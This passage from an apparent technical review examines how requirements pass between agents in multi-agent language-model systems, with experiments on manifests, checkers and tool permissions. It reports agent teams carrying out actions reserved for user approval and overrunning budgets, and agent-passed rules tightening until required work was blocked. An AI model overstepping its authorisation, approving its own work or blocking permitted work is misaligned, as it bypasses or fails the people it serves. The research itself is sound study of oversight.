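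*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews this and later research. On IFScale, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no errors up to a certain number of instructions and then declined quickly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily. When there were many instructions, most errors were omissions.

These limits are probably out of date for simple instructions. The software vendor Arize repeated the test in 2026 and claims in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that newer models can handle about ten times as many. This is the vendor's own measurement, and the test asks models to include given words, which is among the easiest things a principal can ask for.

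Models do worse on harder requirements. In Vasileva's test with deliberately awkward constraints, even the strongest model completed fewer than half of the tasks with seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer. *ComplexIF* (2026) sets constraints over several turns of a conversation, and models met only 37.5% of them on average. Models also had trouble with precise formatting when they did not have to combine constraints, so the number of constraints was not the only reason they failed.

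*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that compliance dropped in nearly all models when a prompt contained more than 15 constraints. In a test by Eliav that Kutomanov summarises, almost every answer from each of five models broke at least one rule when there were 80. The models may still have followed most of the rules, since even a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would follow all 80 in only 1.7% of answers.

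For delegation, it matters more whether requirements for someone else's work interfere with the producer's own. *LIFT* (2026) comes close to testing this because it separates the constraints on one section of a document from those on other sections. When the number of constraints per section stayed the same, constraints on other sections affected frontier models only mildly, while smaller models continued to get worse. A capable writer could therefore probably receive the council's approval rule without much harm to the rest of its work. An orchestrator has more reason to leave out other roles' requirements when the producer is a small model.

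How well a model follows a requirement also depends on the kind of requirement. Kutomanov describes a 2026 study by Mittal in which models had to follow formatting rules while solving another problem. Compliance fell by 2% to 21% overall and by up to 50% for rules about the end of the answer, but it hardly fell for bans. Repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%. For a producer with many requirements, a reminder may therefore work better than a shorter brief.

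### Irrelevant material, cost and confidentiality

The evidence on long inputs counts more against copying the history than against copying the specification. Kutomanov cites the NoLiMa test, in which models had to find a fact that shared no key words with the question. With 32,000 tokens of text, 11 of 13 models scored less than half their short-input scores. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Current models may do better. The earlier compaction experiment found a similar problem with rules at the start of a long history.

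In another study in the same review, Wang and Sun asked models for the latest value of an item that had changed repeatedly. Accuracy fell as the number of tracked items grew, even when the text stayed the same length. This suggests that superseded requirements could do more harm than neutral background. If the council first asked for 800 words and later changed the limit to 600, the full conversation contains both numbers, while a good brief contains only the 600-word limit.

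A short brief also saves tokens, though leaving out the requirements saves little more. Anthropic estimates that systems with several agents use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, partly because they duplicate context. For example, copying a 100,000-token history to four producers would add 400,000 tokens, compared with 1,200 for a 300-token specification.

A selection of information that was once adequate may become inadequate when the rules change. Heng tested a program that decides which data fields an agent needs. It adds a field whenever two situations that require different actions would otherwise look the same. In 200 simulated cases with changing rules, the program allowed no invalid actions and cost 28% as much as sharing every field. Fixed selections either allowed 3,961 invalid actions or blocked 2,618 valid ones. The simulation used structured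 fields, and requirements in ordinary language are harder to compare this way.

Heng also lists privacy and authority among the reasons an agent may be unable to see everything. There is little direct evidence on how confidentiality affects the choice between a full specification and a brief. The earlier privacy experiments suggest that the risk comes mostly from the data, since two of the models leaked more from the full transcript than from a handoff with an explicit rule. A ban on drivers' names reveals very little, but the spreadsheet contains the names. Sometimes a requirement is itself sensitive, such as a private test or a note about a legal dispute, and the orchestrator must then decide whether the producer can work without it.

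### What the writer of the bus briefing can do without

Heng proves that an agent can guarantee a valid action only if some action is valid in every situation that fits what it knows. A writer can therefore do without a requirement if one text would be acceptable whatever the requirement turned out to be. The writer doesn't need the approval rule, because the right text is the same whether or not the council has to approve it, but does need the word limit, because no text is right for both a 600-word and a 1,200-word briefing.

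Passing the test does not mean the writer will choose the acceptable text. A briefing without drivers' names would be fine whether or not the council had banned names, but a writer that has not heard of the ban has no reason to leave them out. Models tend to fill gaps with assumptions. In a repeat of Heng's experiment with the hidden change, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly assumed in 76 of 80 cases that the change had made no difference.

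For a single writer that cannot publish, the council's requirements divide as follows.

| Requirement | Does the writer need it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Only the attached figures | Yes | The writer chooses the figures, and a reviewer may overlook a plausible one from elsewhere |
| A table with the fields route, passengers and cost | Yes | The writer cannot guess the three fields reliably |
| No drivers' names | Yes, unless its copy of the spreadsheet has no names | The names are beside the figures it has to use |
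| 600 words | Yes | The limit affects what to include from the start |
| Approval before publication | No | The agent that publishes has to wait for the approval |

Under PerspectiveGap's strict need-only rule, sending the approval rule to this writer would count as a leak. LIFT's results suggest that the leak would be nearly harmless with a capable model, while omitting any of the other four requirements could spoil the briefing. When an orchestrator is unsure whether a short, non-confidential requirement concerns the writer, including it is usually the less harmful mistake.

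An earlier agent can handle a requirement so that the producer doesn't have to, as with the ban on names. If the orchestrator deletes the column of drivers' names before it passes on the spreadsheet, the writer has no names to copy. This protects the drivers better than an instruction would, as long as the writer can't get the original file another way. The reviewer still needs the ban and the list of drivers, in case the deletion failed.

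Leaving a requirement to a later role is riskier when the requirement affects the text. An editor could shorten a 900-word draft to 600 words, but it would have to decide which routes matter least, perhaps without having seen the spreadsheet. The approval rule does not affect the text, but somebody must still receive it. If the council's system lets the writer publish directly, the writer needs that rule as well.

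## Requirements that span the work of several producers

If the word limit for a briefing is copied into two writers' instructions, as in the earlier example, both writers can keep to it and still produce a briefing twice the intended length. Neither writer can guarantee the limit alone because it applies to the whole text.

Suppose one writer covers the northern bus routes in a briefing and another covers the southern ones. Requirements for the whole briefing then appear in different forms in the two writers' instructions.

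| Requirement on the whole briefing | What the two briefs need |
|---|---|
| No drivers' names | The same ban in both |
| All costs in the same unit | One unit, chosen beforehand and named in both |
| At most 600 words | Two limits that add up to no more than 600 |
| Every route appears exactly once | Two lists of routes with no gaps and no overlap |
| The sections do not contradict each other | Nothing sufficient, so someone has to read both sections |

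The orchestrator has to choose the unit of cost before the writers start. This step is easy to miss because "use the same unit throughout" looks like an instruction that each writer can follow alone. If one writer uses pounds and the other thousands of pounds, each table is consistent and has the three required fields, but the combined table is misleading.

Programmers faced this problem long before language models. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, treats a module as "a responsibility assignment" and holds that decisions affecting several modules must be made before independent work begins. The example is a program that builds an alphabetical index. In a conventional design, each processing step is a module, and almost every module depends on how the program stores its lines of text. The teams have to design that format together, and a later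 change to it affects all their work. Parnas preferred a design in which only one module depends on the format and the others get the characters they need through it. The council could similarly give the whole table to one producer, so that nobody else has to choose a unit.

### A condition for a sound division

A division is sound if every output that satisfies all the local requirements in the producers' briefs, *L*1 to *Ln*, also satisfies the global requirement on the whole output, *G*. This condition concerns what the briefs permit, so an orchestrator can check it before any producer starts.

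*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) similarly describes software as a set of agreements between a client, which calls a piece of code, and a supplier, which does the work. A supplier that subcontracts the job must still keep its promise to the client. The subcontractor may therefore accept more cases or deliver a better result than the original agreement requires, but not fewer cases or a worse result. By the same rule, a brief may ask for more than the council did, but not for less.

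Meyer also assigns each condition to one party and advises against checking it twice, because redundant checks make software more complex. This advice suits code that behaves the same way every time. Language models break clear instructions fairly often, so a final check of the whole output is worthwhile even when the conditions are divided well among the parties.

Engineers who combine parts from different suppliers have made the condition precise. An assume-guarantee contract states what a part may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. (In this literature, a contract is this pair of conditions, not just the checkable part of a specification.) In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026) call a set of local contracts a correct decomposition if their combination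 refines the global contract, meaning that the combination works in every situation the global contract covers and permits no outcome it forbids. They prove that a decomposition is correct if and only if the whole system meets its specification whenever every part keeps its contract.

The method starts from a global specification that is already a list of requirements on individual parts. A word limit for a whole document is not such a list, so someone has to divide the limit among the parts first.

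### Dividing 600 words

Treat the council's 600 words as a maximum. The table shows the longest briefing that each pair of instructions permits.

| Northern brief | Southern brief | Longest permitted total | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 600 words | At most 600 words | 1,200 | No |
| "Keep it short" | "Keep it short" | Undefined | No |
| At most 400 words | At most 250 words | 650 | No |
| At most 350 words | At most 250 words | 600 | Yes |

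Telling two writers to "keep it short" doesn't keep a joint text within 600 words, because each writer may consider 400 words short. Limits of 350 and 250 words work as long as nothing is added when the parts are combined. If an editor adds a title and an introductory sentence totaling 20 words, the writers' limits have to add up to 580.

The fixed split also rules out good briefings that the council would have accepted. A northern section of 400 words and a southern one of 180 make 580 words, but the northern writer has broken its brief. Parnas found the same kind of fault in the index program and classed it as a design error. The specification prescribed the order of certain entries although the other modules did not need that order, which ruled out some simpler designs.

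By a rough calculation, fixed limits of 350 and 250 words allow about 49% of all pairs of section lengths that total at most 600 words. Equal limits of 300 allow 50%, the most that any fixed split can allow. With *n* writers and equal limits, the share is *n*!/*n*^*n*, which is 22% for three writers and 4% for five. These figures overstate the practical loss because they count very lopsided briefings that nobody would want, but the loss still grows with the number of writers. Kanno and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in control systems, where a finer division makes each part easier to plan but means that each plan has to allow for more unobserved behaviour.

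Having the writers work in turn recovers some of the flexibility. *Pacti* (2023), a paper on system design with assume-guarantee contracts, describes an operation called the quotient, which calculates what a missing part must satisfy, given the requirement on the whole and the specification of the existing part. If the northern writer finishes with 310 words, the quotient for the southern writer is 290. This takes longer, because the writers can no longer work in parallel.

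An output can also meet the global limit even if one writer exceeds a local limit. Sections of 360 and 220 words total 580, so an orchestrator that automatically returned the longer section for cuts would waste effort. The council cares about the total, and the local limits are there to make an acceptable total likely.

### Promises that depend on each other

Conditional promises can make a division unsound even when the individual limits fit within the overall limit. Suppose the northern writer promises at most 350 words if the southern section stays within 250, and the southern writer promises at most 250 if the northern section stays within 350. If both write 500 words, the briefing is 1,000 words long, but neither writer has broken its promise, because each was released when the other went over.

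Kanno and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a decomposition is correct if and only if it meets two conditions. First, each assumption about another part must allow everything that part's own requirement allows. Second, there must be no circle of assumptions that the parts can break. The two writers' promises meet the first condition but fail the second.

Making one of the promises unconditional is enough to break the circle. If the northern limit always applies, the southern writer can never use it as an excuse. But the first condition fails if the southern writer assumes a northern section of at most 300 words while the northern brief allows 350. A northern section of 340 words would then follow its brief and still release the southern writer from their promise.

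### Who keeps the total

In the formal part of *Global Coherence*, Heng shows that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. For example, if two agents share 10 units and each uses 6, each is within the limit by its own count, but the total is 12. More checking by either agent would not help, because neither sees the other's spending.

Producers who can all see the running total can still exceed a shared limit if they act at the same time. Suppose a briefing has a limit of 600 words and stands at 400 when both writers check the count. Each sees room for 200 more and adds 150, which brings the total to 700. Meyer describes the same fault in parallel programs, where one process confirms that a queue has space and another fills it before the first can act.

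Heng gives two remedies. One is a single ledger that tracks the total and blocks any spending that would exceed the limit. The other is to divide the budget into fixed quotas, which is less flexible because no agent can use another's unspent share.

Heng tested both on a TeamBench task with a limit of 20 commands for the whole team. The same model, gpt-6-sol, filled all the roles.

| Set-up | Runs over the limit |
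|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team sees a live count | 4 of 5 |
| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Quotas of 14 for the Executor and 6 for the Verifier | 0 of 5 |

Ordinary teams issued 57 to 72 commands. The live count reduced the median from 70 to 29, so the agents responded to it, but they still exceeded the limit. Each row has only five runs, but the difference between the live count and refusal is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

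In an earlier round, the guard made no difference because it counted entries in the task's ledger instead of the commands the limit applied to. Whoever keeps the council's total could make a similar mistake by leaving out the words in the table.

Having software refuse anything that breaks a requirement works better for commands than for text. Software that enforced a 600-word limit this way would cut the briefing off mid-sentence, so a length limit needs a word quota for each section, or an editor with authority to shorten both.

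### When every pair agrees

Shared formats can fail in a way that no check between two agents reveals. In Heng's example, three agents record the length of the same beam. One converts 1 metre to 1,000 millimetres. The next converts millimetres to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, which gives 40 inches. The third converts the 40 inches back to metres and gets 1.016. Each conversion looks plausible alone, and the error shows only when someone compares the final length with the original.

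Checks between pairs of agents are enough if the connections between agents that share information form a tree, such as a chain or a group of producers around one orchestrator that holds all the shared fields. If the connections form a loop, every pair can agree even though the requirements can't all be met together. For example, one check may require sections A and B to use the same reporting year, another may require the same of B and C, and a third may require A and C to use different years. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but not all three.

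Heng applies the result about trees, from database theory, and the rule about loops, from existing mathematics, to teams of agents. The two results give a more specific reason for using an orchestrator than the need for someone in charge, because an orchestrator that holds the shared fields removes the loops. It may not hold those fields if it sees only summaries.

In another of Heng's experiments, agents matched terms between several vocabularies for describing conferences. When a separate agent handled each pair of vocabularies, nine of 40 merged results contained a conflict, and checks on the pairs found none of them. A check on the whole network of matches removed all nine conflicts, but it deleted 47 links to do so and slightly lowered the accuracy of the matches. A single agent that saw all the vocabularies left no conflicts.

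### Two programmers with opposite habits

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on producers that need a common format. In each of its 51 tasks, agents wrote a Python class, which is a unit of code with stored data and several methods that use it. In the two-agent condition, each agent wrote half of the methods without seeing the other's work, and a program joined the results.

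The agents also had conflicting instructions, one to store data as lists and the other as dictionaries, which file each record under a key. Code written for one structure usually fails with the other. Neither agent saw the constructor, the part of the class that sets up the data and so determines which structure it uses. The comparison was a single agent that saw the constructor and had no instruction about which structure to use.

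Chacón Sartori then removed detail from the specification in steps and ran the same tests each time.

| What the specification contains | One agent | Two agents | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% | 30.4 |
| Full descriptions, no examples | 77.8% | 43.0% | 34.8 |
| Simplified descriptions that do not name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% | 29.5 |
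| Only the methods' names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% | 31.3 |

The figures are average shares of tests passed using Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 25.5 to 38.8 percentage points.

Removing detail lowered scores by about 33 points both for one agent and for two. The missing detail therefore hurt the work itself, not only the fit between the parts. The gap of about 30 points between one agent and two existed even with the full descriptions, which specified the data structures both agents should use.

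The scores only partly support Chacón Sartori's claim that the names of the data structures are the critical information. The two agents lost 15 points when the examples were removed and 6.5 when the names were removed. The examples also showed how the data should look, so they may have conveyed the format better than a sentence naming the data structure.

### Coordination and hidden information

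Unlike the single agent, the two agents had to produce compatible code and could not see the constructor. To separate the effects of these differences, Chacón Sartori ran 50 tasks with one agent and with two, with the constructor either visible or hidden. The table gives averages over all four levels of detail.

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
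| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

When the constructor was visible, dividing the work lowered performance by 15.7 points, which is the reported coordination loss of about 16. For a single agent, hiding the constructor lowered performance by 11.2 points, which is the reported loss from hidden information. Both changes together lowered it by 31 points, about four more than the sum of the two, so each problem made the other slightly worse.

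The 16-point coordination cost combines the effect of dividing the work with the effect of contradictory instructions. Even when both agents saw the constructor and were told to keep it exactly as it was, their prompts still contained the opposite preferences for lists and dictionaries, and there was no test of two agents without these imposed habits. The result is also harder to interpret because the two agents ran with a setting that makes output more varied, while the single agent used the most predictable setting.

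Chacón Sartori defends the imposed habits as a stand-in for real differences, such as prompts that teams reuse from earlier projects. That scenario is reasonable, but how often it occurs is unknown. Both models are from 2025 and from one company, and current models might follow a visible constructor more faithfully. The experiment is good evidence that conflicting habits can persist despite a shared specification, but weak evidence of how much an ordinary division of work harms results.

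### What the merging agent repaired

In a separate experiment on 53 tasks, the two agents worked only from the methods' names and inputs, and a third agent merged their code. Some merging agents also received a conflict report from a program that compared the structure of the two parts.

| What the merging agent received with the two parts | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Names and inputs only | 52.7% |
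| Names and inputs, conflict report | 52.7% |
| Full specification | 88.9% |
| Full specification, conflict report | 82.3% |

With the full specification, the merged code scored as high as code from a single agent that had the specification from the start (88.3%). Conflict reports did not improve scores without the full specification, and scores were lower when the agent had both than when it had the specification alone.

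One task, a student records program, shows why a conflict report may not help. One agent stored the students, courses and scores as lists, and the other used dictionaries. The joined code passed none of its 31 tests. The conflict report correctly identified all three mismatches but did not state which structure was right. With the report and the bare names, the merging agent's code passed two tests, compared with 14 with the names alone. With the full specification, which names the dictionary of students, it passed 30.

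The reports were also less informative than their accuracy suggests. With the barest specification, 96.7% of flagged tasks failed, but so did 84% of all tasks. The program also missed cases where both agents used dictionaries but with different keys.

The third agent may have rewritten much of the other two agents' code rather than just merging it. Its scores were close to those of a single agent working from the same information in the main experiment, 55.8% with only names and inputs and 88.6% with the full specification. As far as the scores show, the two agents' code contributed nothing. In the student-records example, the third agent would have had to rewrite code, because one agent's method for adding a student did not accept the inputs that the specification required.

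An agent that works late in the process can therefore rescue a badly divided task, but it needs the full specification and all the parts in one context, and it may have to redo most of the work. That is much less work for a 600-word briefing than for a large program. The council's editor could easily convert the southern costs to pounds and cut 100 words if it had the council's request. If it knew only that the two tables used different units, it would have to guess which unit the council wanted.

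## Carrying requirements as a separate list that can be checked

In the previous section, the agent that merged two halves of a program did well only when it had the full specification. An orchestrator can send every agent the requirements separately from the brief, so that requirements missing from the brief still reach the agent. The table compares three ways to do this.

| Method | Who writes it | Who reads it | Where it can fail |
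|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word copy | The principal wrote the sentences, and the orchestrator or a program selects them | The agents that receive the copy | The selection may leave out a sentence, and an agent may overlook one |
| Typed list, with fixed fields for each requirement | A model, working from the request | Agents, and programs that check the output | The model may omit a requirement or state it wrongly |
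| Access to the original request | The principal | Any agent or program that opens it | An agent may not open it, and every reader has to interpret it again |

A word-for-word copy keeps the force of a "must", but a sentence can lose its meaning outside its context. For example, "Keep it as short as last time" doesn't help a writer who has never seen the last briefing. Access to the whole request solves that problem, though a long conversation may contain limits that the principal has since changed.

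A typed list is the easiest of the three for a program to enforce. Lists worked well in the cases described in earlier sections, where a constraint extractor carried rules past compaction, a list of permitted audiences stopped most leaks, and restoring four fields made blockers binding again. But in the last two cases, the researchers supplied correct entries. In ordinary use, a model has to write the list from the request and can make mistakes.

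### How a requirement manifest works

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a typed list they call a requirement manifest. Each entry pairs a quotation from the request with a condition that a program can check. Suppose two writers share the bus briefing, and the council's request contains the two sentences below.

| Entry | Quotation | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | "The briefing must not exceed 600 words." | north_words + south_words + title_words is at most 600 |
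| M2 | "Do not publish before the council approves." | If publish = 1, then council_approved = 1 |

The conditions use a small formal language. A condition can require that a setting equals a number, that it is at most a number, or that several settings add up to at most a limit. The orchestrator can combine conditions with "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". In M2, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

The manifest then passes through six steps:

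1. The orchestrator, the only agent that reads the request, copies each mandatory sentence and writes its condition. It lists preferences separately, without conditions.
2. A program drops every entry whose quotation does not occur in the request. It also drops conditions that do not follow the formal language.
3. The program numbers the remaining entries, adds an identifier for the task and signs the list. The signature is a code computed with a secret key, which lets software detect any later change.
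4. Before the producers start, the program checks the signature and the format. A bad signature ends the run.
5. The producers propose their parts, and a merging agent combines them into a final decision. The program tests this decision against every condition.
6. If the decision breaks a condition, the merging agent receives its previous answer with the violated quotations and has one attempt to repair it. If the new decision also fails, the system refuses to deliver it.

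If the two sections have 340 and 270 words and the title has 8, the total is 618, so the program sends the briefing back with M1. If an agent tries to publish without approval, the program sends the decision back with M2, and the agent can fix it by saving a draft instead.

The filter in step 2 removes requirements the model invented, but it can also remove real ones. If the orchestrator copies the first sentence as "The briefing should not exceed 600 words", the quotation no longer matches and the program drops the word limit. The program logs the deletion but stops the run only if no entries are left.

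The program also needs trustworthy values for the settings. In the experiment, the output was a set of numbers, so the program could read the values directly. For the briefing, the program can count the words, but it should take council_approved from a record that the council controls, so that the publishing agent can't fill in that value and approve its own work.

The requirement to use only the attached figures is hard to check this way. A program could look up every number from the briefing in the spreadsheet, but it would reject a percentage that the writer had correctly calculated from two spreadsheet figures. It would also miss "passenger numbers nearly doubled", which makes a numerical claim without a number. The orchestrator could define a setting called only_attached_figures and require it to equal 1. But someone would still have to read the briefing to decide the value, so the entry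 would be only as reliable as that reader, even though it would look as exact as the word limit.

### Violations and refusals without an attacker

Chen and colleagues used invented requests about topics such as computer access and payments. In one, granting administrator rights requires a security review, which rules out remote access for a vendor. The team in the example would prefer to grant both and skip the review. Every request includes preferences like these, and following them leads to a forbidden choice if one particular requirement is lost. In the earlier formula, *b* is very low for that requirement, so its loss is likely to show in the output.

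The comparison included free-text summaries and structured handoffs, which list the requirements in fixed fields but have no check. In another version, a model checked decisions made from a structured handoff, again allowing one repair before refusal. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 48 tasks. In the runs with a relay, another model first shortened the handoff to at most 120 words.

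| Handoff | Violating outputs, direct / relay | Refusals, direct / relay | Correct outputs, direct / relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% / 75.0% | 0% / 0% | 37.5% / 25.0% |
| Structured | 56.2% / 56.2% | 0% / 0% | 43.8% / 43.8% |
| Structured, with a model checker | 18.8% / 16.7% | 45.8% / 45.8% | 35.4% / 37.5% |
| Unsigned manifest | 14.6% / 14.6% | 35.4% / 41.7% | 47.9% / 41.7% |
| Signed manifest | 14.6% / 14.6% | 39.6% / 39.6% | 43.8% / 43.8% |

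(The rows for the two manifests add up to slightly less than 100% because one task in each failed for technical reasons.)

Compared with the structured handoff, the signed manifest cut violating outputs by about three-quarters, but it replaced them with refusals and did not increase the number of correct outputs. The agents decided no better than before, since 64.6% of their first decisions with an unsigned manifest broke a requirement. A refusal leaves the council without a briefing, though that is usually better than a briefing that breaks its rules.

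The relay increased violations only in the free-text summaries. Any change to a signed manifest invalidates its signature, even one that keeps the meaning. Software rejected only 2.1% of the signed manifests on arrival, but this relay had been told to keep the format, and one that rewrites more freely would cause more rejections.

Two other open models did the tasks without a relay, on 36 tasks each.

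| Model and handoff | Violating outputs | Refusals | Technical failures | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, structured | 2.8% | 0% | 0% | 97.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, structured, with a model checker | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b, signed manifest | 11.1% | 2.8% | 22.2% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b, structured | 8.3% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| gemma-4-12b, structured, with a model checker | 5.6% | 2.8% | 0% | 91.7% |
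| gemma-4-12b, signed manifest | 16.7% | 5.6% | 0% | 77.8% |

With these models, signed manifests did slightly worse than structured handoffs, with four violating outputs against one, and six against three. The researchers did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. The loss of correct outputs is larger. For gpt-oss-20b, much of it comes from eight tasks in which the orchestrator produced no usable manifest. In five of those, the program dropped every entry, and in three it could not read the orchestrator's output.

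The manifest therefore helped the model that often broke requirements and hindered the two that rarely did. A small test with GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, suggests the same pattern, with no violations in 12 tasks with a structured handoff and one violation with a manifest. The study included none of the strongest models and had only two requirements per task. A list may be more useful when there are twenty.

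In these runs, signed and unsigned manifests had the same violation rates in all three models. In the separate runs with an attacker, signatures protected the list from changes in transit but not from manipulation before signing.

### Checking by code and by a model

In the runs with signed manifests, Chen and colleagues also had a model check the same decisions against the same list as the program, without letting its verdict affect the result. The program caught 78.7% of the 61 decisions that broke a requirement, and the checking model caught 59.0%. All 61 came from Qwen3-8B in runs with an attacker, and the other two models broke too few requirements for a useful comparison. On 28 correct decisions from runs without an attacker, the checking model's false alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points higher than the program's.

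The check is simple arithmetic, so the program can miss a violation only if the manifest omits the requirement or states it wrongly. A model can misjudge a decision even when the list is complete and correct.

Despite this advantage, a signed manifest and a program led to more violations than a structured handoff and a model checker with gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b. Translating sentences into the formal conditions the program needs seems to have introduced more errors than the better check removed. However, the model checker used more tokens. With Qwen3-8B and no attacker, a structured handoff with a model checker used about 1.5 times as many tokens as a structured handoff alone, while the unsigned manifest used about 1.2 times as many.

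### Errors made before the signature

To find out how much of the remaining risk came from the list, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B perfect manifests built from the answer key. Violating outputs fell from 14.6% to zero, and correct outputs rose from 43.8% to 60.4%. Violations had to disappear because the program then enforced exactly the right conditions, but the rise in correct outputs was not guaranteed. That rise suggests that bad entries had also spoiled good work.

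A list that stated every requirement correctly did not reduce the refusals, which stayed at 39.6%. Even with a chance to repair the decision, the agents often failed to choose three settings that met two rules. Violations come mainly from errors in extracting the requirements, but a producer must also be able to follow the list.

Qwen3-8B's own manifests stated 85.1% of the requirements correctly. Its most common mistake was marking preferences as mandatory, which it did in 54 of the 139 entries that passed the filter. The filter can't catch this because the quotations are real. If the council wrote "We would like a chart if there is room", such an entry could make the system reject a good briefing because it had no chart.

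Chen and colleagues then designed a gate that checks the manifest before the program signs it. Its completeness check finds sentences containing words such as "must", "only" or "never" and blocks signing unless valid entries cover all of them. Other checks reject entries whose quotation contains no such word, which filters out many preferences. When applied to the recorded runs without an attacker, the gate rejected 45.8% of legitimate requests with Qwen3-8B, 22.2% with gemma-4-12b and 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b.

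These refusal rates overstate what the gate cost. The table shows how the 34 refused requests had ended without it.

| Model | Refused by the gate | Violating output | Already refused or failed | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| gemma-4-12b | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The gate prevented 16 violating outputs but also five correct ones, and one violating output remained across the three models. This is a best case, because all the requests used the same few sentence patterns that the gate's word list was made for. The council's sentence "Do not publish before the council approves" contains none of the listed words, so the gate would not detect its omission. If the orchestrator did include the sentence, the gate would classify it as a preference and not sign.

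### When the checker's own rules are wrong

People can also write the conditions in advance for a whole workflow. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, describes a proprietary system that uses code to check every handoff against those conditions. In a demonstration, an agent applies a 40% discount although the customer's contract permits only 10%. The invoice is well formed and adds up, so a format check would pass it, but Maat stops the handoff.

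Elina ran Maat on six simulated workflows, such as hospital admissions and insurance claims, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and planting errors in the data. The first version of the article reported better results with Maat in all six. An audit after publication found that the scoring programs for three workflows had counted any early stop as a prevented error, even when the stop was unrelated to the planted error. Elina reviewed all 94 stops by hand and classed 35 (37%) as false alarms caused by faults in the checker, not the agents. If those stops count as failed work, four of the six workflows did worse with Maat than without it.

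A program that gives the same answer every time can therefore be wrong every time. Elina recommends that a checker not treat a harmless change of order as a change of content. A checker that did could reject the council's table for listing passengers before routes.

Elina withholds how Maat builds and applies its rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether other checkers would raise as many false alarms. The reported fixes have passed tests only on saved outputs, not in new runs. The case is better evidence of how easily a checker's benefits can be overstated than of how well such checkers work.

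### Comparing each action with the original request

A rule about actions, such as the council's approval rule, can also stay out of the handoffs altogether. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, tested this with 600 office tasks that allow some actions and require the user's approval for others. For example, an agent may check vendors' bills and prepare a batch of payments but must not send them, although it has the tools for both. None of the tasks contains an attack.

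Without any protection, single agents carried out a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, and teams under a supervisor did so in 11.7%, averaged over five models. The teams' rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. More than 70% of the losses in these teams occurred at the first handoff. Supervisors were instructed to include a heading for the limits of the user's authorisation in every brief, but this evidently did not guarantee that they put the right content under it.

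How often a team lost the limits did not reliably predict how often it broke them. With GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, supervised teams often lost the limits but carried out a reserved action in only 1.0% of tasks. When Sol led teams of the much cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the limits were lost about as often, but the rate of reserved actions rose to 24.9%. Sol rarely took reserved actions as a worker, which had hidden the faults in the briefs it wrote. Developers who save money by putting a strong orchestrator over cheaper producers would lose the protection of having a worker that rarely takes such actions.

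Xu and colleagues compared two remedies. In both, a separate model reads the user's request and writes a rule for each tool, describing what the agents may use it for and whether they may use it now, only after approval, or never. For the council, the agents could read the spreadsheet now but publish only after approval. Software then allows each call, asks for confirmation or blocks it, with a model's help when the permitted use is unclear.

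In one remedy, the rules are written from the original request and kept outside the team, and the software checks every call against them. In the other, each agent passes the rules on with its handoff and can make them stricter but not looser.

| | Rules kept outside the team | Rules passed from agent to agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Fewer with every model, but not zero | None |
| Required calls blocked | At most 3.5% | Up to 54.5% |
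| Largest change in tasks completed | 4.5 points | 36.3 points lost |
| Additional tokens | 6.6–19.3% | 16.2–42.0% |

Agents that passed the rules on did not know what the next agents would need, so they tightened the rules too much. This version would have scored better on a test that counted only unauthorised actions, even though it blocked up to half of the required work.

Like the manifest, the version with outside rules depends on a model that reads the request correctly. That model seems to have done well, since the resulting verdicts separated reserved actions from required ones with 97.7% to 99.2% accuracy. Deciding whether a request permits using a tool may be easier than translating a sentence into a formula, and these requests stated their limits clearly.

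The results probably look better than they would in use. No user took part, so the software approved every request for confirmation and let the call go ahead. The scoring still counted these calls as intercepted. In use, the protection depends on a person reading each request before approving it. The method also covers only actions. It could stop an agent from publishing the briefing early, but it would not detect that the briefing was 900 words long.

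The rules in *MasDrift* stay fixed during a task, but a principal may change a requirement halfway through. Li and colleagues propose software that checks every proposed action against the current version of the rules. If an agent were still working to the council's old 800-word limit after the limit changed to 600, the software would block its submission. The software would also record why it allowed each action, giving the council evidence of its approval, which the finished text cannot provide. The software is a design, and its guarantees depend on every rule already having a correct formal condition.

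### Repairing a handoff that lacks something

Checks at the end of a task find a violation only after the agents have done the work. In *BRIDGE*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) try to repair the handoff itself. Their system starts with a list of the facts a task requires. The list names the agent responsible for each fact and the agent that needs it. As the agents work, the system records which agents have produced, received and used each fact. It can then identify three faults: no agent has supplied a fact, a fact has gone to the wrong agent, or the right agent has received a fact but not used it.

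For example, if the agent that reads the council's spreadsheet leaves out the note about provisional figures, BRIDGE could ask that agent for the note and add the answer to the message. BRIDGE sends the repaired message only after checking that the missing fact has arrived, and otherwise sends the original. This addresses the loss of trigger facts, which a list of rules alone cannot prevent, but only if somebody has put the fact on the list.

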